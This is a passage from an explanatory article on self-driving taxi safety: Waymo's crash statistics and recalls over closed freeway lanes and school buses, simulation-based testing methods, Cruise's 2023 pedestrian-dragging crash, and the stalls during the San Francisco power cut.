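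Both comparisons use reports filed by the companies. For *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS announcement, researchers coded the written accounts by hand. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (ADS stands for automated driving system), Jang (2026) found signs that the wording of such accounts favours the companies. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the self-driving vehicle was the striking vehicle. A language model given only the companies' accounts identified it as the striking vehicle in 7 of them.

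Jang avoided this problem by using the recorded points of contact. In the more severe rear-end crashes, self-driving vehicles hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind, while the ratio for human drivers is one to one. Jang also found that single-vehicle crashes, and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, make up a smaller share of crashes for self-driving vehicles than for human drivers. These results support Waymo's breakdown by crash type, but they don't measure how often the vehicles crash.

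### Average drivers and empty taxis

Critics object that the average driver is a poor standard because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Streetsblog called the human safety bar "way too low" in a headline. Waymo replies that comparison with the average shows how its service changes current risk, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Insurance claims allow a partial comparison. A study with the insurer Swiss Re found that Waymo's cars, over 25 million miles, had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall, and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models with better safety equipment. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference, but the study doesn't isolate careful drivers.

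A Waymo driving to a pickup has no occupants who could be injured, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Jang found that 52% of driverless vehicles in the federal crash reports were empty. In a sample of 167 driverless crashes, 28% caused an injury, compared with 66% of human crashes. The share was 44% for crashes in which the self-driving vehicle had someone inside, so empty vehicles account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity.

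This affects the injury figures more than the airbag figures, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. Crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82%, which is good evidence that Waymo has fewer substantial crashes and not just fewer occupants.

Empty trips also add traffic. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of the company's miles in California carry no passenger. If the share were exactly half everywhere, Waymo would have about 1.34 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger, still 64% below the human rate per mile. At 18% of the human injury rate, Waymo would have to drive more than five miles for each human mile it replaced before its service caused a net increase in injury crashes. This margin is wider than the one Waymo gives, which is that total driving would have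 to rise by more than 80% before crashes increased.

### New software, missing roads and deaths

Waymo pools the miles driven by every version of its software. It argues that safety researchers often pool different versions of a technology, and that smaller groups would give less certain results. However, a bad update could go unnoticed in the total. If a new version drove 10 million miles and had serious crashes at the human rate, it would have about two, and Waymo's overall reduction in serious crashes would fall only from 95% to 92%. Even with no serious crashes, 10 million miles would be too few to show that the new version was better than human drivers. The company therefore relies on other tests before it releases an update.

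The record also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little, and the five cities get hardly any snow. Quartz (2026) adds that the taxis drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped. The human benchmark comes from the same cities and kinds of road, so the comparison is fair there but can't be extended to others. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California regulators took Waymo's driverless cars off freeways in November 2026 after repeated incidents in construction zones. A good record on city streets does not contradict that decision. Crash counts also miss dangerous or illegal driving that doesn't cause a collision.

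Waymo includes deaths in its figures for serious crashes but does not report them separately, saying it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. At the national rate, about three people would have died over Waymo's 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would only just be significantly better. The national rate also includes rural roads and freeways, which makes it a poor benchmark for city streets.

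For indirect evidence, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but the test could include only crashes that humans had, so it couldn't show whether the software would make fatal mistakes that humans don't.

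### Tesla's unpublished mileage

Tesla's driverless taxis can't be compared with Waymo's in this way. Companies must report crashes to the federal government, but not how far their vehicles drive without a human driver. IIHS says that only Waymo provides this mileage, which makes it impossible to know how common crashes are at other companies. Ten crashes in a million miles would be alarming, but ten minor crashes in 20 million miles would be a good record.

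Tesla's safety claim for its supervised software does not show how safe its driverless taxis are, because human supervisors may have prevented crashes that a driverless car would have had. Jang's method does not need mileage data, but its comparison with human drivers ends in 2024, before Tesla's taxi service began. There is still no public evidence that Tesla's driverless taxis are safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

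### Importance sampling

Testing in simulation is cheaper than driving, but rare failures still take a long time to measure. If a car fails with probability p on each simulated trip, n trips give an estimate with a relative error of about

relative error = 1/√(np).

An error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures. If the car fails once in a million trips, this takes about 100 million trips.

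Importance sampling makes the failures happen more often and then gives each one less weight. The tester changes the probabilities in the simulation, so that other drivers cut in or run red lights more often. If a failure occurs in scenario x, its weight is

w(x) = P_real(x) / P_test(x),

where P_real is the scenario's probability in ordinary traffic and P_test is its probability in the altered simulation. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of trips.

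In the ideal case, the tester makes every type of failure 10,000 times as common, so that the car fails once in 100 trips instead of once in a million. About 10,000 trips then produce 100 failures, each with a weight of 1/10,000. Their total weight is 0.01, and dividing that by 10,000 trips gives the correct rate of one in a million. The tester gets the same 10% error with a ten-thousandth of the trips.

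The method works less well if the altered traffic provokes only some of the failures. Suppose that half of the car's real failures happen when another vehicle cuts in, and the other half when the car brakes hard for a shadow on an empty road. The tester makes cut-in failures common but leaves shadow failures as rare as before. In 10,000 trips, there is a 99.5% chance that no shadow failure appears. The test then reports about half the true failure rate, with a small statistical error that doesn't reflect the missing failures. If a shadow failure does appear, it has a weight of 1, and the estimate jumps to about 100 times the true rate. The estimates from many such tests would average to the true rate, but almost any single estimate would be wrong.

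Changing the traffic too much can also let a single crash dominate the estimate. Suppose that drivers cut in dangerously at one opportunity in 10,000, and a simulator raises this to one in ten. Each opportunity without a cut-in then multiplies the weight of the trip by 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11. After 100 such opportunities, the weight is about 37,000. If the car then crashes for an unrelated reason, the estimate counts that crash about 37,000 times. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) uses neural networks to choose better test probabilities when many things can vary at once.

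### Training other traffic to cause crashes

Feng, Sun and colleagues at the University of Michigan reduced this problem in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023) by changing the behaviour of traffic only at critical moments. They started with a model of ordinary traffic built from recordings of human driving, then used reinforcement learning to train the vehicles around the test car to create danger. At each critical moment, a neural network determines how much to raise the probability of a hazardous manoeuvre, and the system records the change so that it can weight the result accordingly.

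Dangerous moments are too rare for standard reinforcement learning to learn much from ordinary trips. Feng and colleagues removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together, which is why they call the method dense reinforcement learning. For example, according to Mcity, the university's test centre, the method would keep another driver running a red light but cut the long stretches in which everyone behaves as expected.

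The researchers also tested a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on a highway track and an urban track. Augmented reality added virtual vehicles to the traffic its software perceived, so the researchers could test the car in near-crashes without putting anyone in danger.

A poster by Feng and colleagues reports that the method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times as efficient, which would reduce 250 million miles of ordinary testing to between 2,500 and 250,000 miles. The gain depends on recognising the critical moments in advance. If a car brakes for shadows on an empty road, the method would not make that failure more common in testing, because the moment looks uneventful.

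### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing, which researchers applied to self-driving cars in 2018, looks for the most likely way to make a car fail but doesn't estimate how often the car fails overall. A reinforcement learning agent controls parts of the simulation, such as a pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors. It earns more reward for likely events than for unlikely ones, and it receives a large penalty if the simulation ends without a crash. The penalty is smaller if the car came close to crashing, which guides the search.

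Suppose a car hits a pedestrian in two scenarios. In the first, she suddenly sprints into the road, which has a probability of one in 100 million. In the second, she steps out slightly late while a sensor misjudges her position, which has a probability of one in 100,000. The agent should prefer the second scenario, which is more useful for engineers to fix. But the search only finds individual failures, so finding ten of them doesn't show whether the car crashes once in a thousand miles or once in a billion.

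Engineers can train a planner on the failures such a search uncovers. *Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms* (2022) applies this idea to a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Once the policy has been trained on those failures, avoiding them is only weak evidence of safety, and engineers need a new search to look for others.

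### Newer simulators and missing hazards

More recent work tries to estimate a crash rate for a whole driving environment. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that produces realistic traffic and unusual hazards, and uses it to test Autoware's planner in about 6,000 episodes, which took 936 hours of computing. The planner received the exact positions of surrounding objects and the state of the traffic lights, so the test excluded perception errors. It crashed about once every 240 miles, which the paper describes as about 2,000 times the human rate.

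That ratio is probably too high. The human rate behind it, 1.86 per million miles, almost exactly matches the national rate of crashes rather than of crashed vehicles. Using the rate of crashed vehicles lowers the ratio to about 1,300. The human rate also leaves out unreported crashes. Even with both corrections, the planner looks far from safe, and the test found its weaknesses without endangering anyone.

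All of these methods measure the crash rate in the simulator, which may differ from the rate on the road. If the model of human driving has people running red lights a tenth as often as they really do, the simulated car will have about a tenth as many crashes with red-light runners. Running more trials reduces random error but doesn't correct this bias. Developers can check for such bias by comparing simulated and real rates for common events, such as being hit from behind.

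That check doesn't help with a hazard that nobody thought to include in the simulator. Importance sampling can make a rare event common, but it can't produce an event that has zero probability in the simulator. For example, a simulator with no freeway construction zones would never show that a car drives into them, however many miles it ran. Waymo says that driving with nobody at the wheel reveals situations that "humans or simulations might unconsciously smooth over".

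## Closed freeways and school buses: errors that returned after a software fix

Waymo's taxis drove into closed freeway lanes in spring 2026 and again that autumn, after the company had updated their software. They also kept illegally passing stopped school buses after an update intended to prevent it. Most such errors do not appear in crash statistics.

Both problems led to recalls. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to NHTSA and correct it. For Waymo, which owns its fleet, a recall usually means a software update. NHTSA publishes the reports, but they are the company's own account of what went wrong.

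### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo described the first events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 April, a taxi in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a planned construction zone. The same thing happened five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the fleet's response to closures. On 18 May, seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

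Waymo updated its driverless vehicles between 16 and 29 June. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority over other freeway hazards, and slow the car if it might already be inside one. Waymo also improved its tracking of planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered one. It began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, but news reports put the return of freeway service in late July, so the June date may refer to driving without public passengers.

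Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that eight more taxis entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo released an update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three taxis drove into a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

The next day, on Interstate 280, a taxi tried to pass police conducting a traffic break, in which patrol cars drive slowly across the lanes to hold back traffic. The taxi moved briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

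The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. The order stays in force until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide the following week and filed two recalls on 19 November.

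One recall covers closed freeway lanes. Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the recall, and its taxis are staying off freeways for now. The other covers junctions where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a taxi obeyed an officer's directions but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished the update for this second recall on 6 November.

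Each November recall covers 4,488 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gave the number as 3,871. That is the figure in the June filing, which covered only the fifth generation.

### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a news report about a Waymo taxi in Atlanta. The taxi came out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped bus near children getting off, and turned left around it.

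Waymo filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), it traced the fault to two features that were each reasonable alone. Waymo had designed the taxis to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 then changed how the taxis predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a taxi waiting for a school bus as an obstruction, and the taxi set off while the bus's stop arm was still out.

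Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions from this fault.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether an earlier recall had worked. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the date Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Austin school district documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six. In one Austin case, a taxi stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

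The query is not a finding that the update failed. Most incidents could have come after the update even if the taxis had improved, because that period was much longer. About eight weeks passed between the first known case and the end of the update, while the query came almost a year later. Suppose there were 20 violations in those eight weeks and 30 in the next 36 school weeks. Then 60% came after the update, even though the weekly rate fell by two-thirds. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate how the rate changed.

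Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging but incomplete evidence, because schools close for much of the summer and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and acts on it. The first known case, in September 2025, did not lead to a citation.

### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

At least one violation after the update had a different immediate cause. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi met a school bus that was picking up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) uses video to reconstruct what happened.

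The taxi, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No". The taxi drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and the car behind followed it. Four other cars had already passed the bus while the taxi was waiting.

The software had therefore stopped the taxi correctly, and the taxi proceeded because an assistant answered its question wrongly. The NTSB has not explained the assistant's error, and as of its March account it had not determined the probable cause of this or the other Austin incidents. A fix to the driving software can work as intended and still not prevent violations caused this way. If taxis asked about 500 buses a month and assistants answered 1% of the questions wrongly, there could be five violations a month even with perfect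 driving software.

A mistaken "no" is also more dangerous than a mistaken "yes", because it may send the taxi past children crossing the road rather than just keep it waiting. A safer design could require a second person to confirm a "no", or keep the taxi stationary until its own cameras detect that the stop arm has folded away. Waymo's freeway remedy in June relied more on remote assistance, so the quality of these answers matters there too.

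### Why an open road can be off limits

A planner mostly works to keep the car away from physical objects. On a closed freeway, the danger may be out of sight, indicated by a line of cones that people treat as a barrier by convention. If the cones stand 20 metres apart, a car 2 metres wide fits easily between them. The lane behind them may be empty for hundreds of metres, so a planner that considers only distances to objects will rate it as the safest lane on the road.

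A construction worker may then step out from behind a parked machine. At 29 m/s (65 mph), a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs 60 metres to stop, even if it reacts instantly.

A traffic break has a similar effect because the police create a stretch of empty road ahead of their patrol vehicles. Other software on the car may classify these vehicles as slow traffic with room to overtake. The planner has to combine their flashing lights, their weaving and the behaviour of the drivers behind them to infer that nobody may pass.

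A self-driving car must remember an officer's hand signal as well as recognize it. A signal to stop still applies after a van blocks the car's view of the officer, but a policy that acts only on what the sensors currently detect would lose the instruction. The collision behind the November recall fits this description, although the published accounts don't establish whether a failure of memory caused it.

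A driver should normally make way for a school bus, but must stay still when its red lights are flashing. The duty to stop can also depend on the road's layout and state law. East Oltorf Street has five lanes and nothing dividing the two directions, so oncoming traffic had to stop as well.

Five human drivers passed the bus on 12 January, so a policy trained to imitate traffic recorded at that stop would have learned to break the law. Reinforcement learning avoids this only if the reward function includes the rule. Neither NHTSA nor Waymo has said how the company trained the parts of the software involved in any of these events.

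### Stated causes and possible explanations

In its June filing to NHTSA, Waymo attributed the freeway entries to software that put too much weight on avoiding other hazards "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. These two faults need different repairs. A car that doesn't recognise a closure needs better perception or more training examples of closures. More examples won't help if the car recognises the closure and enters anyway, because the software then needs to give the closure more weight relative to other hazards.

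The other hazards may have included merging traffic. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area taxis, told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as it approached a point where lanes were merging. The planner may have rated the merging traffic as more dangerous than the empty lane behind the cones.

A simplified planner shows how the two faults can combine. It enters the lane if the expected cost of doing so is lower than that of staying in traffic:

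P(lane closed) × closure penalty < P(collision in traffic) × collision penalty.

If staying in traffic carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of collision and the penalty for a collision is 80,000 points, the expected penalty for staying is 8 points. If the penalty for entering a closed lane is 5 points, the car enters even when the network gives a 100% chance that the lane is closed. Engineers might raise the closure penalty to 50 points and find that the car behaves correctly at every clearly marked closure. But where the network gives only a 10% chance that the lane is closed, the expected penalty for entering is again 5 points, so the car still enters.

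This illustration shows how a sensible correction can pass its tests and then fail on a closure with fewer cones or worse light, but it does not describe Waymo's planner. Waymo has not said how many of the entries involved each fault. It says a separate layer checks every plan against traffic laws, but outsiders can't tell whether that layer approved these plans or lacked the information to reject them.

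Waymo was more specific about the cause of the school bus incidents, and its account explains why taxis that had stopped started moving again. It does not obviously explain the Atlanta case, in which the taxi drove out of a side street and around the bus. In its query, NHTSA is looking for the causes of the later incidents, which may include the original fault, mistakes by remote assistants and problems nobody has identified yet.

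### Violations without a collision

Waymo calls the November recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" and says that nobody reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane events. When it recalled the school-bus software, it pointed out that the taxis could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus. Its safety board also considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. A company that reports and corrects its mistakes is doing what the recall system requires, and close monitoring may partly explain a large number of recalls.

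The California DMV judged that the freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the taxis kept entering places where people were working. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo, NHTSA raised a similar concern that breaking traffic laws around school buses could increase the risk of a crash, whether or not one had happened yet.

The lack of collisions on the freeways is weak evidence that the entries were safe, because the November recall lists only 11 of them. If each had carried a 20% chance of a collision, there would still have been about a 9% chance of no collisions in all 11. The true risk was probably much lower, but 11 events can't establish that. Waymo's good crash record doesn't show the entries were safe either, because it leaves out freeways.

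The argument about pedestrian detection also has a gap, because children getting off a bus may walk out from in front of it, where an approaching car can't detect them. The Santa Monica taxi braked hard when a girl emerged from behind an SUV, but still hit her. The law makes everyone stop so that a child's safety doesn't depend on a driver's reactions.

Repeated errors are also more serious in a fleet than among human drivers. If one person misreads a row of cones, the next driver may still read it correctly. Waymo's taxis run much the same software, so many of them can make the same mistake, and seven entered closed lanes on a single day.

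### Testing a repair

In its letter, NHTSA asked for much of the information an outsider would need to judge a repair. It requested every relevant test with its results and pass criteria, every related design change since March 2020, and the number of times each taxi had encountered a stopped school bus. In the recall report a week later, Waymo wrote that it had installed the correction after "successful validation", but it did not describe the tests.

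Replaying the incidents that prompted the fix is a necessary test but an easy one, because the engineers designed the fix around them. A better test uses variants that the developers kept out of training. For a freeway closure, these might differ in cone spacing, weather, light, merging traffic and the vehicle blocking the view. Holding back whole types of closure also helps. The taxis in Phoenix drove past signs, those in the Bay Area drove between cones, and the one on Interstate 280 tried to pass moving police cars during a traffic break. A taxi that handles a thousand versions of the Phoenix closures might still fail at the traffic break.

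By the rule of three, if the software passes 300 test variants without a failure, its failure rate in similar situations is probably below 1%. If the fleet encounters 1,000 freeway closures a week, it could still enter up to 10 closed freeways. Lowering that limit to one a week requires passing 3,000 variants without a failure, and each revised version of the software needs new variants.

A repair can also introduce new faults. Retraining a neural network adjusts numbers that affect many kinds of behaviour, and the school-bus fault appeared after a change to how the taxis predicted other road users' behaviour. Developers can look for these faults by running the old and new software through the same scenarios. Suppose the old version fails 100 out of 10,000 and the new one fails 85. The total has improved, but the new version may have corrected 40 failures and introduced 25 new ones. Engineers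 need to examine those 25 before release because one could involve a child at a bus stop.

Testing the freeway repair would also require checking for unnecessary braking. The June software slowed the taxi when it detected a possible construction zone. If it does this on an open freeway, the traffic behind may run into the taxi.

### Release and monitoring

Companies often install new software on a few vehicles first, so that a serious fault affects only part of the fleet. Waymo released its school-bus correction in stages over 12 days. A staged release can quickly reveal a common new fault, but confirming that an update has fixed a rare fault takes far longer.

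The eight freeway entries between 1 October and 6 November average about one every 4.6 days. The table shows how long the updated taxis would have to drive to have a 95% chance of another entry if an update made no difference.

| Share of the fleet with the update | Days of driving needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 14 |
| 50% | 28 |
| 25% | 56 |
| 10% | 139 |

A short trial on a tenth of the fleet would therefore have provided almost no evidence about this fault. The real waiting times are probably longer, because several taxis can enter the same closure, so the entries are not independent. A developer can save time by sending test cars with safety drivers to known closures, which they would encounter far less often on ordinary trips.

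Monitoring is more convincing if the developer decides in advance what would count as failure. For school buses, the limit might be one violation per 10,000 encounters. A fleet that meets 5,000 stopped buses a month would be at that limit if it averaged one violation every two months. The rule could be to suspend the software after three violations in a month. A fleet at the limit would trigger this in only about 1.4% of months, while one with ten times as many violations would trigger it in about 88%. Without such a rule, a company can always treat the latest violation as one more case to fix. The count also has to include violations found in the taxis' own recordings, since police citations will miss some.

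Until there is enough evidence, the company can shrink the operational design domain. Keeping the taxis off freeways stops them from entering closed ones, whether or not the planner has learned to recognise a closure. After an earlier recall over flooded roads, Waymo similarly tightened its weather limits and changed its maps. NHTSA accepted these changes as an interim measure but told the company that it still had to describe a final remedy.

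School buses are harder to exclude because they stop on ordinary streets throughout a city. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, but the company declined, saying its recent updates were sufficient. The taxi on East Oltorf Street passed the bus about five weeks later.

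## Recovering from failure: Cruise's 2023 crash and the San Francisco power cut

Keeping taxis off freeways prevents some failures, but driverless cars also have to cope with those that still happen. After a collision, a human driver can get out and look, while a driverless car has to infer what happened from its sensors, choose between stopping and moving, and perhaps wait for advice from someone hundreds of miles away. In San Francisco, a Cruise taxi wrongly moved after a crash in 2023, and many of Waymo's taxis failed to move when they should have during a power cut in December 2025.

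### The crash on 2 October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal near Market Street. The impact threw her in front of an empty Cruise taxi in the next lane, and the Nissan's driver fled. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated how Cruise had dealt with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the taxi's data. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with parts of Exponent's blacked out.

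The table combines Exponent's findings with the merged timeline in Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). Times are in seconds from the moment the taxi hit her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian. The taxi, at 17.6 mph, does not predict that she will enter its lane. |
| About −2 s | The taxi's software begins to lose track of her. |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the taxi's lane, about 6.5 m ahead. |
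| −0.3 s | The software classifies her correctly as a pedestrian for the last time. |
| −0.25 s | Having detected something in the lane, the software commands braking and steering. |
| 0 s | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph. The software records a side impact. |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 s | The taxi stops. |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, with her underneath. |
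| 3.8 s | A wheel slips because her body is resisting the movement. |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect while the taxi is moving. |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers a stop. |
| 8.8 s | The taxi comes to rest. |

The second movement dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

### Why the taxi moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software estimated how badly someone might be hurt and chose a response. It treated anything other than a vehicle or large object as a person, so its failure to classify the pedestrian made no difference at this stage. But it also had to work out where the impact had occurred from the positions of nearby objects just beforehand. The pedestrian was so close that the taxi's body hid most of her from the lidar sensors. They detected only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her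 beside the taxi.

The software would have made an emergency stop for a frontal impact. For a side impact, its response was milder: to stop in the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but the map labelled the lane's edge wrongly, so the software rejected the position and the taxi drove on to find another. The taxi would probably have stayed still if the software had located the impact correctly or if the map had been correct.

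The taxi stopped because a check on its own condition found that the left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a loss of driving ability. Without that check, the taxi might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 m).

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so a spare computer running the same software would have made the same mistake. The public report describes a neural network that predicted how other road users would move, but it attributes the car's second movement to the impact location and the map. It does not mention reinforcement learning.

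Koopman argues that the information available to the software was enough to raise suspicion. The software had tracked a pedestrian until another car hit her, lost track of her a few metres away, and then registered a collision. A camera showed her legs throughout the dragging. He would have required a remote assistant's approval before the taxi moved again, and *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) reaches the same conclusion. The taxi stopped for only a twentieth of a second, too briefly for anyone to intervene.

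### The recall and the missing evidence

Cruise recalled 950 driverless systems in November 2023. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the defect could make a car pull over when it should stay stopped, for example after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground. To remedy this, Cruise changed the collision detection software, and it reported that an updated car would have remained stationary after the 2 October crash.

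The repair had to pass that test, but the test was easy, as it was for Waymo's recalls. The update also addressed only one way of misjudging a collision. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, citing the recall and the fact that Cruise had stopped operating. Because Cruise had stopped, its driverless taxis provided little evidence of whether the repair worked more widely.

On 24 October 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit, saying that the company had not disclosed the car's second movement, in which it dragged the pedestrian, and that the agency had learned of it elsewhere. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Staff tried to play the full video at the briefings but did not mention the dragging, and connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the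 video properly. The firm found no evidence that Cruise intended to mislead officials.

A video that ends at the first impact shows the car braking for a person whom another driver has thrown into its path, but misses the failed recovery, which begins less than two seconds later. Cruise's remote staff saw some of it live, but the company did not interview them until more than a week after the crash. A useful crash record therefore has to continue until the vehicle's final stop and include what the remote staff saw and did.

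### Dark traffic signals in San Francisco

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its taxis to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a taxi could also request confirmation of its choice from a remote assistant. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

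The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and had little trouble for the first few hours. By evening, they were sending assistants far more requests than usual. A Waymo manager told city supervisors that assistants took longer to answer and that some taxis waited at junctions for a reply, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The waiting taxis added to already bad traffic jams. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m., about an hour after the surge in requests began.

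*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports the scale of the problem using figures from Waymo and the city's own records. Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 Waymo taxis in the affected area had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes each, or more than 53 hours in total. The taxi eventually drove on in 96% of cases, leaving up to 64 in which someone may have had to retrieve it.

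A stopped taxi delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo told the supervisors that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on the hotline. The taxis' source of help and the city's way of reporting a stuck taxi had therefore failed at the same time.

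### How the queue for help grows

The following example uses invented numbers to show how this can happen. A fleet has 800 taxis, and each normally needs help once every four hours, independently of the others, so the fleet makes 200 requests an hour. Ten assistants, each taking one minute per request, can handle 600 an hour. More than ten requests arrive in only about one of every 1,400 minutes, so taxis rarely wait.

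Then the power fails, and each moving taxi asks for help once every 40 minutes. The fleet now sends 1,200 requests an hour, twice what the assistants can handle, and the queue initially grows by ten taxis a minute. If W is the number of taxis waiting and t is the time in hours, then

rate of change of W = 1.5(800 − W) − 600,

which gives

W = 400(1 − e^(−1.5t)).

After half an hour, about 210 taxis are waiting, and after an hour, about 310. The queue levels off at 400 only because a stopped taxi doesn't send new requests. At that point, half the fleet is standing still, and each request takes 40 minutes to reach an assistant.

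The assistants were busy only a third of the time when failures were independent, but there were too few of them for the power cut because it affected every taxi. If jammed junctions are also harder to judge and each answer takes two minutes, the queue levels off at 600 taxis and the wait at two hours.

The company could hire more assistants. A team of 25 could handle 1,500 requests an hour, enough for the surge, but would be busy only 13% of the time on an ordinary day. Reducing the number of requests is cheaper. If the taxis resolved two-thirds of the extra cases themselves, they would send about 530 requests an hour, and the original ten assistants could just keep up.

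Waymo employs 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles across the country, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* That ratio is hard to judge without knowing how many requests each taxi makes and how long each one takes. San Francisco supervisors also questioned Waymo's reliance on operators as far away as the Philippines. In this example, distance matters less than the surge of requests from many taxis at once, although it could matter more in an emergency that damaged communications.

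### What Waymo and regulators changed

Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests. Its software update gave taxis information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. The company also promised to revise its emergency procedures and training for first responders.

Removing a check may also remove some protection. The remote assistant in Austin wrongly cleared a taxi to pass a school bus, but assistants may sometimes stop taxis from making mistakes. To judge the trade-off, outsiders would need to know how often assistants told a taxi not to cross. Waymo did not include that figure in its account of the power cut.

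Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, according to Fortune (2025). Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that he told Reuters regulators should demand proof that a company can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could knock out traffic lights, block roads, start fires and damage phone networks, and the taxis might have to move off evacuation routes.

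The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid rides, began examining the stoppages in January 2026. Waymo initially withheld the number of stalled vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It later disclosed the totals but claimed confidentiality for the detailed data. The city wants the location and duration of every stoppage because a taxi that blocks a fire station for five minutes may do more harm than one that blocks a quiet street for an hour.

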